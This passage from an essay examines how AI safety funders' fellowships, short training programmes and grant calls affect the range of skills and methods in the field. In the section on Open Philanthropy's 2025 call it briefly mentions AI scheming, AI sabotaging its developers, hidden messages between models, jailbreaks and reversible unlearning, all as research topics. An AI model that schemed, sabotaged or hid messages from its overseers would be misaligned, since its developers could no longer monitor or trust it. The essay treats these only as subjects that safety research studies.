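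Myers also found that the NIH's targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost. So a funder can sometimes get scientists to change direction at a reasonable cost. But it has to find people able to make that change, and the scientists Myers studied were already trained.

### Patient funding and smaller grants

Scientists may also stay with familiar methods because a failed project can make their funding harder to renew. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of paying for biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, supports people for five years at a time, lets them change projects, tolerates early failure and usually renews their first term. An ordinary NIH grant is shorter, pays for a project described in advance and is harder to renew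 if the project fails.

The study followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The researchers weighted the second group to resemble the first and compared how each group's output changed over time. They estimated that HHMI appointment raised the number of papers scientists published by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also explored more new topics and published more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

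This is good evidence that funding terms affect what established scientists try, but it has limits. Howard Hughes did not choose scientists at random, and its selectors may have seen promise that the comparison could not account for. It also gave them more money, so the effect of patient funding is hard to separate from the effect of the extra money. Its scientists were exceptional to begin with, so similar terms might do less for an average researcher, or for a newcomer who has no method yet to depart from.

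There is more research on whether to give a few researchers large grants or many researchers small ones. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely for *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (2020). Most of the arguments they found favoured spreading money more widely. Many of the empirical studies also found that results per dollar stayed flat or fell as grants grew.

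That fits the two-method example, in which the next researcher on a crowded method adds little. But the number of arguments on one side doesn't show how strong they are, and the empirical studies mostly counted publications and citations. More importantly, the arguments and studies are about the size of grants, not the variety of work they fund. Some research also needs expensive equipment or a large team, which small grants cannot pay for.

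The best-known example of patient funding that succeeded comes from AI. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme on neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Most machine-learning researchers preferred other methods at the time. Geoffrey Hinton led the programme, and its members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. CIFAR mainly supported fellowships and meetings, while the members' universities paid their salaries.

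In *Deep learning* (2015), LeCun, Bengio and Hinton credit the group that CIFAR brought together with reviving interest in neural networks around 2006. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in ImageNet, a competition to recognise the objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best entry. Within a few years neural networks had become the standard method, and companies were competing to hire people who understood them.

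This case is more relevant to skill diversity than the studies of grants are, because CIFAR helped preserve a rare kind of expertise until other people wanted it. This cost CIFAR little, since other institutions paid for most of the work. But three scientists describing their own success are not neutral witnesses, and they would probably have continued without CIFAR, though perhaps more slowly. The 2012 breakthrough also needed fast graphics chips and a huge set of labelled photographs, neither of which CIFAR had planned. Histories are rarely written about unfashionable programmes that stayed unfashionable for good reason, so a funder cannot infer from one success how many such programmes it would have to support to get another.

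### If there is a deadline

CIFAR waited eight years for the ImageNet result, and the scientists in the Howard Hughes study had five-year terms that the institute usually renewed. If transformative AI arrives in three years, a new programme on either schedule would finish too late. The ring of 100 researchers in Zollman's model is an extreme case of the same problem, taking about a hundred times as long to gain less than one percentage point of accuracy.

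A deadline can also make variety not worth pursuing, even in a field large enough to benefit from it. Suppose the figures in the two-method example describe ten years of work, and that 100 researchers working for three years achieve as much as 30 working for ten. With only three years left, the field is in effect below the threshold of 38 people, so everyone should use A. With these numbers, B is worth pursuing only if there are at least 3.8 years left.

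Kitcher's model of competing theories includes urgency directly. A community can put everyone on the more likely theory, gaining u₁ if it is true and losing u₁ if it is false. Or it can divide its effort and gain a smaller amount, u₂, if the work settles the dispute. Let q₁ be the chance that the more likely theory is true, q₂ the chance that the other is true, and p the chance that researchers working on a true theory solve its problems. If there are enough people to work on both theories, dividing the effort is better when p × u₂ is greater than (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

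If the chances are 0.55 and 0.45 and p is 0.5, dividing the community is better as long as u₂ is more than a fifth of u₁. If the chances are 0.8 and 0.2, dividing it is never better. A deadline makes p smaller because researchers have less time to solve the problems. It probably also makes u₂ smaller, because the answer comes later and leaves less time to use it. So a short timeline favours concentration most strongly when one option looks clearly better. When the options look about equally good, dividing the effort may still be worthwhile.

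People who already have unusual skills are an important exception. In the two-method example, suppose that three years remain and that 31 of the 100 researchers know only B. If they need two years to learn A, retraining them gives a 0.33 chance of success, while leaving them on B gives 0.36. Had all 100 known A from the start, the chance would have been 0.38. A deadline is therefore a reason to train fewer new specialists in B, but not necessarily a reason to retrain existing ones. If a funder does not know the deadline, the best way to divide its money depends on how likely the early and late scenarios are.

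These models also assume that researchers can recognise success. Kitcher's chemists can tell whether a proposed structure is correct, and the entrants to ImageNet could count their errors. In AI safety, a method may appear to work on today's systems but fail on more capable ones, possibly when it is too late to try another. Even a field with little time may therefore benefit from having some people with different skills, who can look for mistakes that the majority's methods would miss.

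## What do PhD fellowships buy that short training programmes do not?

A PhD fellowship pays a student for several years without tying the money to a particular project. With most research grants, a professor wins money for a specific project and hires students to carry it out. Students with fellowships depend less on those grants, so they have more say over what they study. If one topic proves a dead end or a more important one appears, they can often switch without applying for new money.

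A PhD fellowship suits a funder that doesn't know which research will matter in five years' time. The funder can leave the choice of topic to the student, who has time to learn what a ten-week course couldn't teach. But training takes years, and transformative AI may arrive before the student graduates.

### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy chose five classes of doctoral students in AI and machine learning between 2018 and 2022. According to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), fellows received $40,000 a year to live on, $10,000 a year for research, and tuition and fees until the end of the fifth year of their doctorate. Open Philanthropy looked for strong academic records and an interest in the long-term effects of AI. Fellows could work on any topic in AI, with a "broad mandate" to decide which research would be most valuable. Open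 Philanthropy also planned to bring them together once or twice a year.

Some of these students would have done a doctorate anyway. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), the last call for applications, invited even students who already had funding to apply. The fellowship offered them freedom and the company of others interested in AI's long-term effects, rather than the degree itself.

The table combines Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* with its announcements of the 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022 classes. The last column shows each total divided by the number of fellows.

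| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Total | Per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Over 180 | 7 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | Over 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | Over 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 4 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | Not published | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

Open Philanthropy and its main donor, Good Ventures, published different figures for 2021. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* lists $1.3 million for five fellows, while Open Philanthropy lists $1 million for four but profiles five. Good Ventures probably kept an early estimate that Open Philanthropy later revised. The same seems to have happened with the first class, for which Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists $1,135,000. The $300,000 gap in 2021 is roughly the cost of one fellow, so most likely five students won places and one never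 took the money or gave it up early.

On these figures, the average fellow cost about $218,000. A full doctorate can cost far more, since the average includes many fellows who were already partway through theirs. Adam Gleave, for example, was in his fifth year when he joined the 2022 class. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Scholarships — Scholarship Support (2019)* records a separate award of about $547,800 for one student's four years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), or $137,000 a year. The 2022 average is also low because another funder, the Future of Life Institute, paid half the cost of five fellows. Counting each of them as half a fellow raises the 2022 average to $216,000.

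As of November 2025, Open Philanthropy's grants database listed no class after 2022, and Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have explained publicly why the programme stopped. Students who began their doctorates with the last class could still be receiving money in 2027. Cost alone probably isn't keeping Coefficient Giving from reviving the fellowship. All five classes cost about $8.7 million, less than 1% of what it expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. Even at the MIT price, $10 million would pay for 18 complete doctorates.

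### PhD fellowships after 2022

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for binding regulation of AI, has run fellowship programmes since 2021. Its PhD fellowship is named after Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships* sets out terms much like Open Philanthropy's: five years of tuition and fees, an annual stipend of $40,000 at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and a $10,000 research fund. FLI may extend the funding beyond five years.

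The main difference is that Buterin fellows must work on "AI existential safety", research that could help prevent AI from causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Work that makes AI systems more capable qualifies only if it is part of a coherent plan to reduce that risk. Open Philanthropy had no such rule. Its 2019 class included Aidan Gomez, who was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, and its 2020 class included Cody Coleman, who was making advanced models cheaper to produce.

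But FLI's rule restricts the purpose of the research more than its methods. A fellow could develop a mathematical formalism for analysing advanced AI, or argue that the field's current list of problems is misguided. A student with an unusual approach to preventing a catastrophe might therefore fit quite well.

FLI lists 15 technical PhD fellows: eight from 2022, three from 2023 and two each from 2024 and 2025. Five of them were also Open Philanthropy fellows, so together the two programmes chose 51 different people, counting all five profiled in Open Philanthropy's 2021 class. That is far fewer than the 500 or more people Arb Research thought were working on iterative alignment in 2025.

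Buterin fellows also have to agree to donate half of their gross pay to charity if, within two years of finishing, they join a company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence and not pushing for strong regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. The pledge could help keep skills varied by making students less inclined to train for those companies' jobs, which mostly call for fast experimenters. It could also discourage good applicants who don't want to rule out those jobs.

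The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is not taking applications for the programme in autumn 2026. It says it is reassessing the programme and has no date for a decision. FLI has also paused its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship*, which offers similar terms to policy students. Students who want five years of funding to work on AI safety currently cannot apply to either of the two best-known schemes.

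The Cooperative AI Foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* is a smaller alternative, open until 20 December 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems and people can work together and avoid conflict, including how to stop AI systems from colluding. Fellows receive budgets for computing, conferences and wellbeing, but most need to fund their living costs from elsewhere. In the previous round, the foundation offered a few exceptional candidates up to $40,000 a year for living expenses and capped support at three years. It had originally promised to renew support for the whole doctorate as long as the student stayed in the field.

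The Cooperative AI Foundation chose 14 fellows from 240 applicants for 2026, according to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. Three are taking doctorates in statistics, cognitive science and information, and others use game theory or study how people deliberate in groups. Among the 41 Open Phil fellows, only Jon Gauthier's profile named a department outside computing and engineering, MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences. The comparison is rough because the foundation's numbers are small and some profiles don't name a department. But it suggests that a narrow topic can attract a wider range of disciplines than an open one, if it interests several of them.

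### Programmes lasting weeks or months

Several organisations offer to prepare people for AI safety work much faster than a PhD does. Harvard Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow* advertised a nine-week programme in London that ran from February to April 2026. The *ERA:AI Winter 2027 Fellowship* lasts ten weeks in Cambridge, with separate tracks for technical safety, governance and the technical side of governance. Some fellows in both programmes can get funding to continue after the official end. ERA offers its best fellows funded posts of six months or more, and Pivotal reported that 70% of recent fellows who applied for an extension received funding for up to six more months.

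These programmes can be much cheaper per person than a doctorate. Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge AI Fellowship* records a grant of about $768,000 from Open Philanthropy to ERA for a summer programme. If the grant paid for 30 people, a hypothetical number, it came to about $26,000 each, so eight of them would cost about as much as one average PhD fellow.

Short programmes are not always cheap, though. Almeida (2026), in *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute*, reports that Anthropic offers $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month in computing for four months. That comes to roughly $125,000 per fellow, not counting the time of the Anthropic researchers who mentor them. This is more than half the average cost of an Open Phil fellow, for a fraction of the time. The money buys access to computing power and experienced people, which many doctoral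 students lack.

After two years in the job, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy argued enthusiastically for short programmes. He wrote that AI safety organisations were competing for the few people who could be productive immediately, while many talented outsiders lacked the training and contacts to get in. Three months could be enough to change someone's career, as one such programme had changed his, and former participants often went on to mentor others. He also thought training people was a sensible investment when nobody was sure what the field should be doing, which is close to the argument for PhD fellowships.

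His evidence was mostly rising numbers of applications and his own experience as a grantmaker and former fellow. Rising applications show that people want to enter the field, not that a programme makes them better researchers. In the discussion that followed, one reader cited data showing that about 80% of former participants in MATS, the mentoring programme, were working on AI safety and 10% on making AI more capable. Those figures are encouraging if the aim is to keep people in the field, but they don't measure whether those people brought new skills to it. A selective programme may also choose people who would have found safety jobs anyway.

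The length of a programme also limits what it can teach. In nine or ten weeks, a participant can learn how the field defines its problems, complete a small project and find a future colleague or employer, but few people could learn a branch of mathematics from scratch. Participants therefore tend to rely on skills they already have or methods their mentor can teach quickly. Anthropic's programme, for instance, is for empirical projects in areas such as interpretability, AI control and security. It could quickly train more good experimenters, but it isn't designed to train theorists.

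A short programme can still widen the field's range of skills by recruiting experts from other fields. The same grantmaker suggested workshops for economists on the possibility of explosive economic growth, and programmes for experienced cybersecurity professionals who wanted to work on AI. Ten weeks might be long enough to introduce an economist to AI safety. A doctorate makes more sense when funders can't recruit people from another discipline who already have the missing skill.

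### Does a doctorate leave room for new ideas?

An anonymous forum user argued that funders should offer PhD scholarships more generally to students interested in AI safety. Funders were already supporting several select groups of early-career researchers, and the user thought the field's other doctoral students were not much weaker on average. Students with their own funding could negotiate for a better university, a better supervisor and more freedom, and might also draw professors into the field. The user suggested at most three scholarships a year, perhaps restricted to leading universities, and thought the time spent reading 100 applications would be small compared with the research three students could do in five years.

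Open Philanthropy had already made some awards of this kind. Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships — Scholarship Support (2018)* describes about $159,000 in scholarship support for two students over two years, part of an effort to expand technical AI safety research.

One commenter doubted that more scholarships would give students much freedom, because good candidates rarely go without funding and even funded students usually need to work on something their supervisor finds exciting. The author replied that students could choose supervisors already interested in safety. That would help them work on safety, but probably on the kinds of safety research those supervisors already do.

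A member of Open Philanthropy's staff doubted that the wider pool of students was nearly as strong as the select groups. She also explained that most Open Phil fellows were not early-career AI safety researchers. The scholarships would have supported people already committed to the field, whereas the fellowship gave machine-learning students with broader interests a reason to consider AI safety.

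In a later discussion, some people defended the doctorate as a good place to look for entirely new approaches to alignment. They said it offers three to five years of secure funding, which is enough to try at least two risky ideas if the supervisor doesn't interfere. Supervisors also provide some mentoring, and students learn to write for other machine-learning researchers. One defender, who made grants to individuals, was unsure that unconditional stipends outside a university would work better, because a talented young researcher also needs mentors, feedback and sometimes access to the most advanced models.

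A critic answered that this would work only for students who could ignore the opinions of everyone around them, including their supervisor. Supervisors benefit when their students publish well-regarded papers and get good jobs, so they have a reason to help their students, but also to steer them towards questions that conference reviewers will recognise. A student who spends three years on an idea that fails may have little to show a future employer, even if trying the idea was sensible.

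The critic used the Buterin fellowship as an example. At the time, FLI asked applicants for a technical specification of their research and a supervisor's promise to support it, and then asked for a progress report of about a page each year. The critic accepted that these requests were reasonable. But nobody can write a technical specification for an approach they haven't found yet, and professors have an incentive to promise support when a student brings money. FLI publishes a list of sympathetic academics, and the critic guessed that only one or two of the dozen he knew something about would be happy to supervise a student who was truly exploring.

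Another participant was slightly more hopeful. He could name three or four supervisors who would be suitable if they agreed at the outset not to require publications. He thought a mathematics department might be better for this work than a machine-learning one, though he expected suitable places to be rare there too. He found the usual PhD more reasonable for incremental work on existing methods.

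These numbers are impressions from people who already thought that most mainstream research missed the central problems. Nobody seems to have asked professors or their students how much freedom the students have. Still, the concern about incentives is serious. Unlike the established scientists whom Howard Hughes funded, a doctoral student funded for just as long still needs a thesis that a committee will accept and papers that will help with the next job.

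The first critic proposes that funders who want new approaches say so, and tell students that journals, conferences and professors cannot judge whether they have succeeded. This would cost almost nothing. FLI's rules already allow some conceptual work, but they don't include such a statement. The statement would protect students only while the funding lasts. To make the risk worth taking, someone would also have to offer jobs to people whose ideas failed for good reasons.

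### Did the fellowships make the field's skills more varied?

The 41 Open Phil fellows with profiles have fairly varied skills within machine learning. Noam Brown used game theory to build a poker program that beat top professionals. Daniel Kunin applied tools from physics to explain how neural networks learn, and Tan Zhi-Xuan combined AI with philosophy and cognitive science to infer people's goals. About a dozen of the profiles, or nearly 30%, mention theoretical work or provable guarantees, whereas theory made up 8% of the works in Arb Research's review.

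That comparison somewhat overstates the fellowship's advantage. The theory in the profiles is mostly about how learning algorithms behave, which is quite different from the agent foundations research that the field now lacks. The profiles also date from the start of the fellowships, so they show what kinds of student Open Philanthropy selected, but not what those students learned because of the funding.

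Later careers are more informative, although neither Open Philanthropy nor FLI seems to have published a complete record of them. Several Open Philanthropy fellows became prominent in experimental safety research. Dan Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, Ethan Perez joined Anthropic, and Gleave co-founded the research organisation FAR.AI. Others became professors, including Aditi Raghunathan at Carnegie Mellon and Chris Maddison at Toronto. Some went into building AI. Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models, and Brown joined OpenAI, where he worked on models that reason at length before answering.

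Gleave's research is an example of what a doctorate can allow. He found that one game-playing system could defeat another by behaving in ways that looked almost random. By 2022 he was investigating whether systems better than any human had the same weakness, and he and his colleagues later used this kind of attack to beat one such system, a Go program. The work needed experience with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and years spent on one line of research. A ten-week project could hardly have covered all of it, though a company or a nonprofit might have supported it just as well.

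The fellowship also seems to have given students skills they could transfer when the field changed. OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, the same month that Open Philanthropy made its award to that year's class. Those students could turn to language models during their doctorates without asking a funder to approve a new project, and Perez and Hendrycks both did influential work on them. This is a reason to fund people rather than projects. But if most fellows use that freedom to move to the same popular topic, the field becomes more adaptable but not much more varied.

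FLI's list of its fellows' results supports the same conclusion. Nearly all of the 15 papers concern language models. Eleven come from the laboratory of Zhijing Jin, a fellow of both programmes who is now an assistant professor at Toronto. Her fellowship profile described using causal inference, a set of methods for working out what causes what, to make language models easier to explain. Papers from her laboratory also borrow from economics, for example to test whether AI agents will share a limited resource or take advantage of one another's contributions. So even research on the most popular subject can use methods from other disciplines, and a fellow who becomes a professor can teach those methods to new students. However, one productive laboratory is not representative of all 15 fellows.

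None of this shows what the fellows would have done without the money. A good test would compare the methods they used five years later with those used by applicants who narrowly missed a place. Open Philanthropy received more than 1,100 applications for its first four classes, so it may still have the records to do this. There are so few fellows that the comparison would detect only large effects. If 20% of the unsuccessful applicants went on to use uncommon methods, a study with 41 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting a rate of 50% among the fellows, but would probably miss a rate of 30%.

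Short programmes teach many more people, so they could produce better evidence sooner if they recorded which methods participants used before they arrived and a few years after they left. Published figures on jobs and extensions don't include this information. A mathematician who becomes another tester of language models counts as a success in those figures, even though the field may have lost a skill it needed.

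## Do Open Philanthropy's academic grants widen the field or steer it?

Universities employ experts in nearly every discipline that AI safety might need, so a funder could use academic grants to bring in almost any skill. Professors already have their own methods and teach them to students. But a funder that wants useful proposals usually has to tell professors what it will pay for, and its choices affect who applies and what they propose.

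In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited proposals for technical work. The funder planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if it received enough good applications. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Open Philanthropy encouraged both experts and people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply.

To start an application, researchers only had to send a 300-word expression of interest, and they could expect an answer within two weeks. Open Philanthropy then asked promising applicants for a research plan and a budget, and aimed to decide within about two months. People could submit several ideas, even if they weren't sure they would accept the money. In its forum announcement, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, Open Philanthropy described the call for proposals as partly an experiment to find out how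 much demand there was.

The money could pay for computing, a project of six months to two years, a start-up package for a new professor's laboratory, or a research organisation outside the universities. A two-year project grant covers less than half of a five-year doctorate, so a professor who depends on such grants will probably use mostly skills that the laboratory already has. A start-up package, by contrast, helps someone begin a career of training students. If that person uses an unusual method, every year the field could gain new people who know it.

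### What was on the list

Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas. It starred eight as favourites and marked three with a dagger to warn that proposals would have to meet a high standard. The table sorts the areas by the main method a researcher would need. This sorting required judgement, because Open Philanthropy grouped the areas mostly by problem.

| Main method | Areas | Favourites | High bar | Does it depend on language models? |
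|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing or changing a model's behaviour | 10 | 6 | 0 | Almost entirely |
| Studying a model's internal workings | 6 | 2 | 0 | Mostly |
| Building models that are easier to understand | 2 | 0 | 1 | Yes, but on new designs |
| Theory of how models learn and generalise | 1 | 0 | 0 | Less than the rows above |
| Conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Entirely new approaches to alignment | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

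Sixteen of the 21 areas (76%) mainly need experiments on trained models. In Arb Research's review, 82% of works rely on such experiments, so the list roughly matched the field's existing mix of methods. All eight favourites are among these 16. The closest to an exception is estimating rare misbehaviour, which uses the structure of a model's internal activity to calculate the probability of an output too rare to find by random sampling. This work could suit people who are strong in mathematics.

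Open Philanthropy gave priority to work within its 21 areas, but said it would fund some work outside them. A researcher in agent foundations would probably have had to apply under one of the two areas in the bottom rows, both marked with a dagger. None of the 21 areas was specifically about economics, proofs that software meets its specification, or the behaviour of large groups of AI systems. Some missing subjects had another route, since the funder was also running calls on AI governance and on better tests of AI capabilities.

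Open Philanthropy encouraged variety within experimental work. It wanted research on the features that a model represents internally to diversify beyond sparse autoencoders, the most widely studied approach at the time. It also starred alternatives to adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to respond properly. This gave researchers a reason to leave these crowded techniques, but mostly for others that people with the same background could learn.

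The lack of theory is odd given Open Philanthropy's reasons for the call. It expected many safety techniques to fail once AI systems became much more capable than people, and thought that preventing this would probably require fundamental research. In a footnote, it conceded that such research can take decades to become useful, but thought there might still be time if dangerous capabilities arrived slowly, if society decided to slow AI development, or if AI assistants sped up the research. Even so, it didn't star its one theoretical area, and it put a dagger beside entirely new approaches.

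Open Philanthropy took seriously the possibility that no current approach would work on AI far more capable than people, so the dagger doesn't mean it thought the work unimportant. It may have added the dagger because it expected many weak proposals for new approaches, or doubted that its staff could tell which were good. It acknowledged that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, and didn't claim that these were the most important.

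The evaluators' training may therefore limit the skills that the funder pays for. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises places for trainee grantmakers, profiles two of the technical team's program officers. Both list interpretability among their interests, and one used to do research on it. Staff can learn about unfamiliar areas, but according to the advertisement, writing one section of a call for proposals usually takes a long literature review and conversations with many outside experts.

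### How the details affect proposals

Open Philanthropy advised applicants considering several research areas to avoid those marked with a dagger, which had a higher bar, and ideally to choose a starred one. Suppose a professor could write either a starred proposal with a 25% chance of success or a high-bar one with a 10% chance. If both took the same effort, the high-bar project would have to be worth more than 2.5 times as much to her to be the better choice. A professor of algebra who could do neither would probably not apply. The stars therefore mainly redirect people who already have a suitable skill, while the choice of areas has more influence on which skills applicants have.

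The rules for each area narrow the options further. In its guide to the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) limited research on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developers' rules) to cases where the model competently pursues a harmful goal. It expected simple mistakes to disappear as models improved. It also cared more about inputs that trigger misbehaviour by accident than about deliberate attacks.

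Another rule concerned unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model. An eligible method had to withstand an adversary with full access to the model. In Open Philanthropy's preferred test, the adversary sees some of the deleted facts and tries to recover the rest by any means. The guide cites several studies in which existing methods failed to remove the information.

Someone who already works on unlearning or jailbreaks could meet these rules by changing the problem they study while keeping most of their methods. Outsiders can also learn things from the rules that they might not guess, such as why a method that seems to delete knowledge may only hide it. This kind of steering probably makes the research more useful without reducing the variety of skills in the field, but it doesn't bring in many new ones.

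Staff can also steer a project after the researcher applies. Open Philanthropy told some applicants to revise and resubmit and, according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), kept the form open for them until 15 July, three months after the deadline. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes investigators "steering and reshaping" the proposals they receive. Comparing first drafts with final versions would show whether reviewers mostly corrected misunderstandings or moved people towards methods the reviewers knew.

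### What the money bought

The public record makes it hard to tell how Open Philanthropy divided the money. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date, but not the call it came from. The grants include $885,000 to the University of Texas at Austin for AI safety research, which may have come from the 2025 call, and $3.6 million to MIT for research on AI trends and impacts, which fits none of the 21 areas well.

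Open Philanthropy had earlier recommended $562,128 over two years for David Bau's research on language model interpretability at Northeastern University. At that price, the planned $40 million budget would have paid for about 70 university projects. The real number could be very different, because the call also covered small grants for computing and large ones for new organisations.

The call was probably a minor part of the funder's technical grantmaking. MATS puts the technical team's 2025 grants at over $150 million. If the call cost the planned $40 million, the team awarded at least 73% of that money outside the call. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 226 public grants by the funder that year, but the total covers many kinds of recipient and doesn't separate newcomers from established grantees.

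Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 request for proposals, and two years later it published a review of which projects its money had paid for and what they had achieved (Open Philanthropy, 2017). A similar review of the 2025 call could settle whether that call brought in new skills, particularly if it covered the methods applicants had used before.

Open Philanthropy also funds academics through other organisations. It gave FAR.AI $12 million for grants to academics and independent researchers. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI had too few evaluators to take open applications, so it considered only people nominated by experts, though it planned public calls later. As in hiring, requiring a personal reference puts people from distant disciplines at a disadvantage. But the grants did extend beyond language models. One went to Nicholas Tomlin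 at the University of California, Berkeley, to explain the decisions of systems that play games such as chess and Go better than any human.

### What academics can apply for in late 2026

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, relies less on open calls. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that the funder's grants usually come from its own research rather than from applications. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed on 25 January 2026. It will probably open more governance calls but has not set a date. The technical team also seems to expect more calls, since its trainees may help write them.

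Academics can still apply for money to train people or bring them together. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* has no closing date and explicitly includes people from outside computer science and machine learning. Its examples include a conference for economists, a retreat for law students and a course to move software engineers into information security. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to the university's science faculty, put the average grant at about $300,000.

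This call covers a wider range of disciplines than the technical one did, but it isn't meant to fund research. Coefficient Giving says it is unlikely to give a university laboratory general research funding through it, though it may support a training programme or event that the laboratory hosts. For example, an economist might get money for a conference on transformative AI but not for research to present there.

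For part of 2026, economists and health researchers had a better option. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised a Coefficient Giving call worth $10–30 million for research on how transformative AI could affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The call covered economic and policy consequences but not technical safety, and it closed on 21 August. A newer Coefficient call, *Project Tailwind*, is for people who want to found AI safety initiatives.

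The move away from open calls could make the field's skills more or less varied. An open call lets a stranger suggest a method the staff have never considered, which is less likely when the staff decide what they want and then look for someone to do it. But staff can also recruit people with a rare skill who would never have answered a call. The initial $10 million for Tsimerman's mathematics institute equaled a quarter of the planned budget for all 21 areas in 2025.

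### Other academic programmes

Schmidt Sciences is another possible source of funding for university scientists. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Schmidt Sciences' 2025 money went to 27 grants, averaging about $370,000 each, through a programme for foundational research. It ran another call in 2026 but didn't publish the total. Most of the foundation's AI work aims to make AI more capable or broadly beneficial.

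Open Philanthropy also helped fund Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme the US National Science Foundation launched in 2023. It was broader in one way than the 2025 call, because a learning-enabled system can be a robot or a vehicle as well as a language model.

Calls for proposals on narrow topics can attract skills that Open Philanthropy's list missed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI companies, supports research through its AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, following calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents and synthetic content. One recipient, the California Institute of Technology, is using AI to detect protein-based biological threats. This project probably requires knowledge of biology, which few of the 21 areas on Open Philanthropy's list would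 have needed.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is a funding call for research on safety when many AI systems interact. Universities and other nonprofits can apply, but companies can take part only as partners. Open Philanthropy's list touched on this subject only in places, such as work on hidden messages between models. Although each call covers only a few topics, together they make the field's funding more varied because their gaps differ.

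### Does a list of topics narrow the field?

Any list of topics a funder wants to support gives researchers a reason to neglect other topics. This matters more when one funder provides about half of the money for AI safety research outside AI companies. Professors who win its grants will train students in the methods it prefers, and some of those students may later judge proposals or help write the next list. A preference that came from a few evaluators' backgrounds could then look like the considered opinion of the field.

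But a funder without a list isn't necessarily neutral. People already in the field can learn what funders want by talking to them, while a cryptographer at a university with no AI safety group has to guess. Open Philanthropy told newcomers to read its reasons for concern before looking for areas that suited their expertise. It also reported that many researchers had recently switched into safety and done influential work. Without such guidance, grants would probably go even more often to people the funder already knows.

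Myers found that even small changes of topic are expensive, which suggests that a list of research areas will mostly attract people who already work on similar topics. Most of the 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call needed experiments on neural networks, so the call probably brought more machine-learning researchers into AI safety without adding many new kinds of skill, though records of the awards could show otherwise.

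How much a grant widens the field depends largely on whether the funder specifies a problem or a method. Open Philanthropy specified a method for control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would stop an AI that was trying to sabotage its developers. It called for realistic tasks, a defending team and an attacking team. An experimenter new to the field would know how to begin, but a logician would have little to offer. For entirely new approaches, it asked applicants to explain clearly how their work would prevent or reduce scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims. A logician could propose work of that kind, but would have much less guidance on how to begin.

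Funders could describe the failure they want to prevent and offer detailed experiments as examples. They would also need reviewers who could recognise a good proposal in logic or economics. The MATS advertisement for trainee grantmakers lists AI safety papers, earlier mentorship programmes and jobs at safety organisations among the desired backgrounds, though these matter less for generalists. People with those backgrounds are likely to know the same areas as the existing staff, so Coefficient Giving may need to bring in reviewers from other disciplines before it can safely relax its standards for unfamiliar work.

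## What have government institutes added?

Coefficient Giving's evaluators know AI safety well but may struggle to judge a proposal in logic or economics. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI companies' models, looked for advisers from a wider range of disciplines. On 30 July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists for research on alignment and AI control. AISI names seven experts who guide the fund's research. Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln are theoretical computer scientists, and Marcelo Mattar is a professor of psychology and neuroscience. Others work closer to AI safety, including the machine-learning professors Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control.

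### An agenda arranged by discipline

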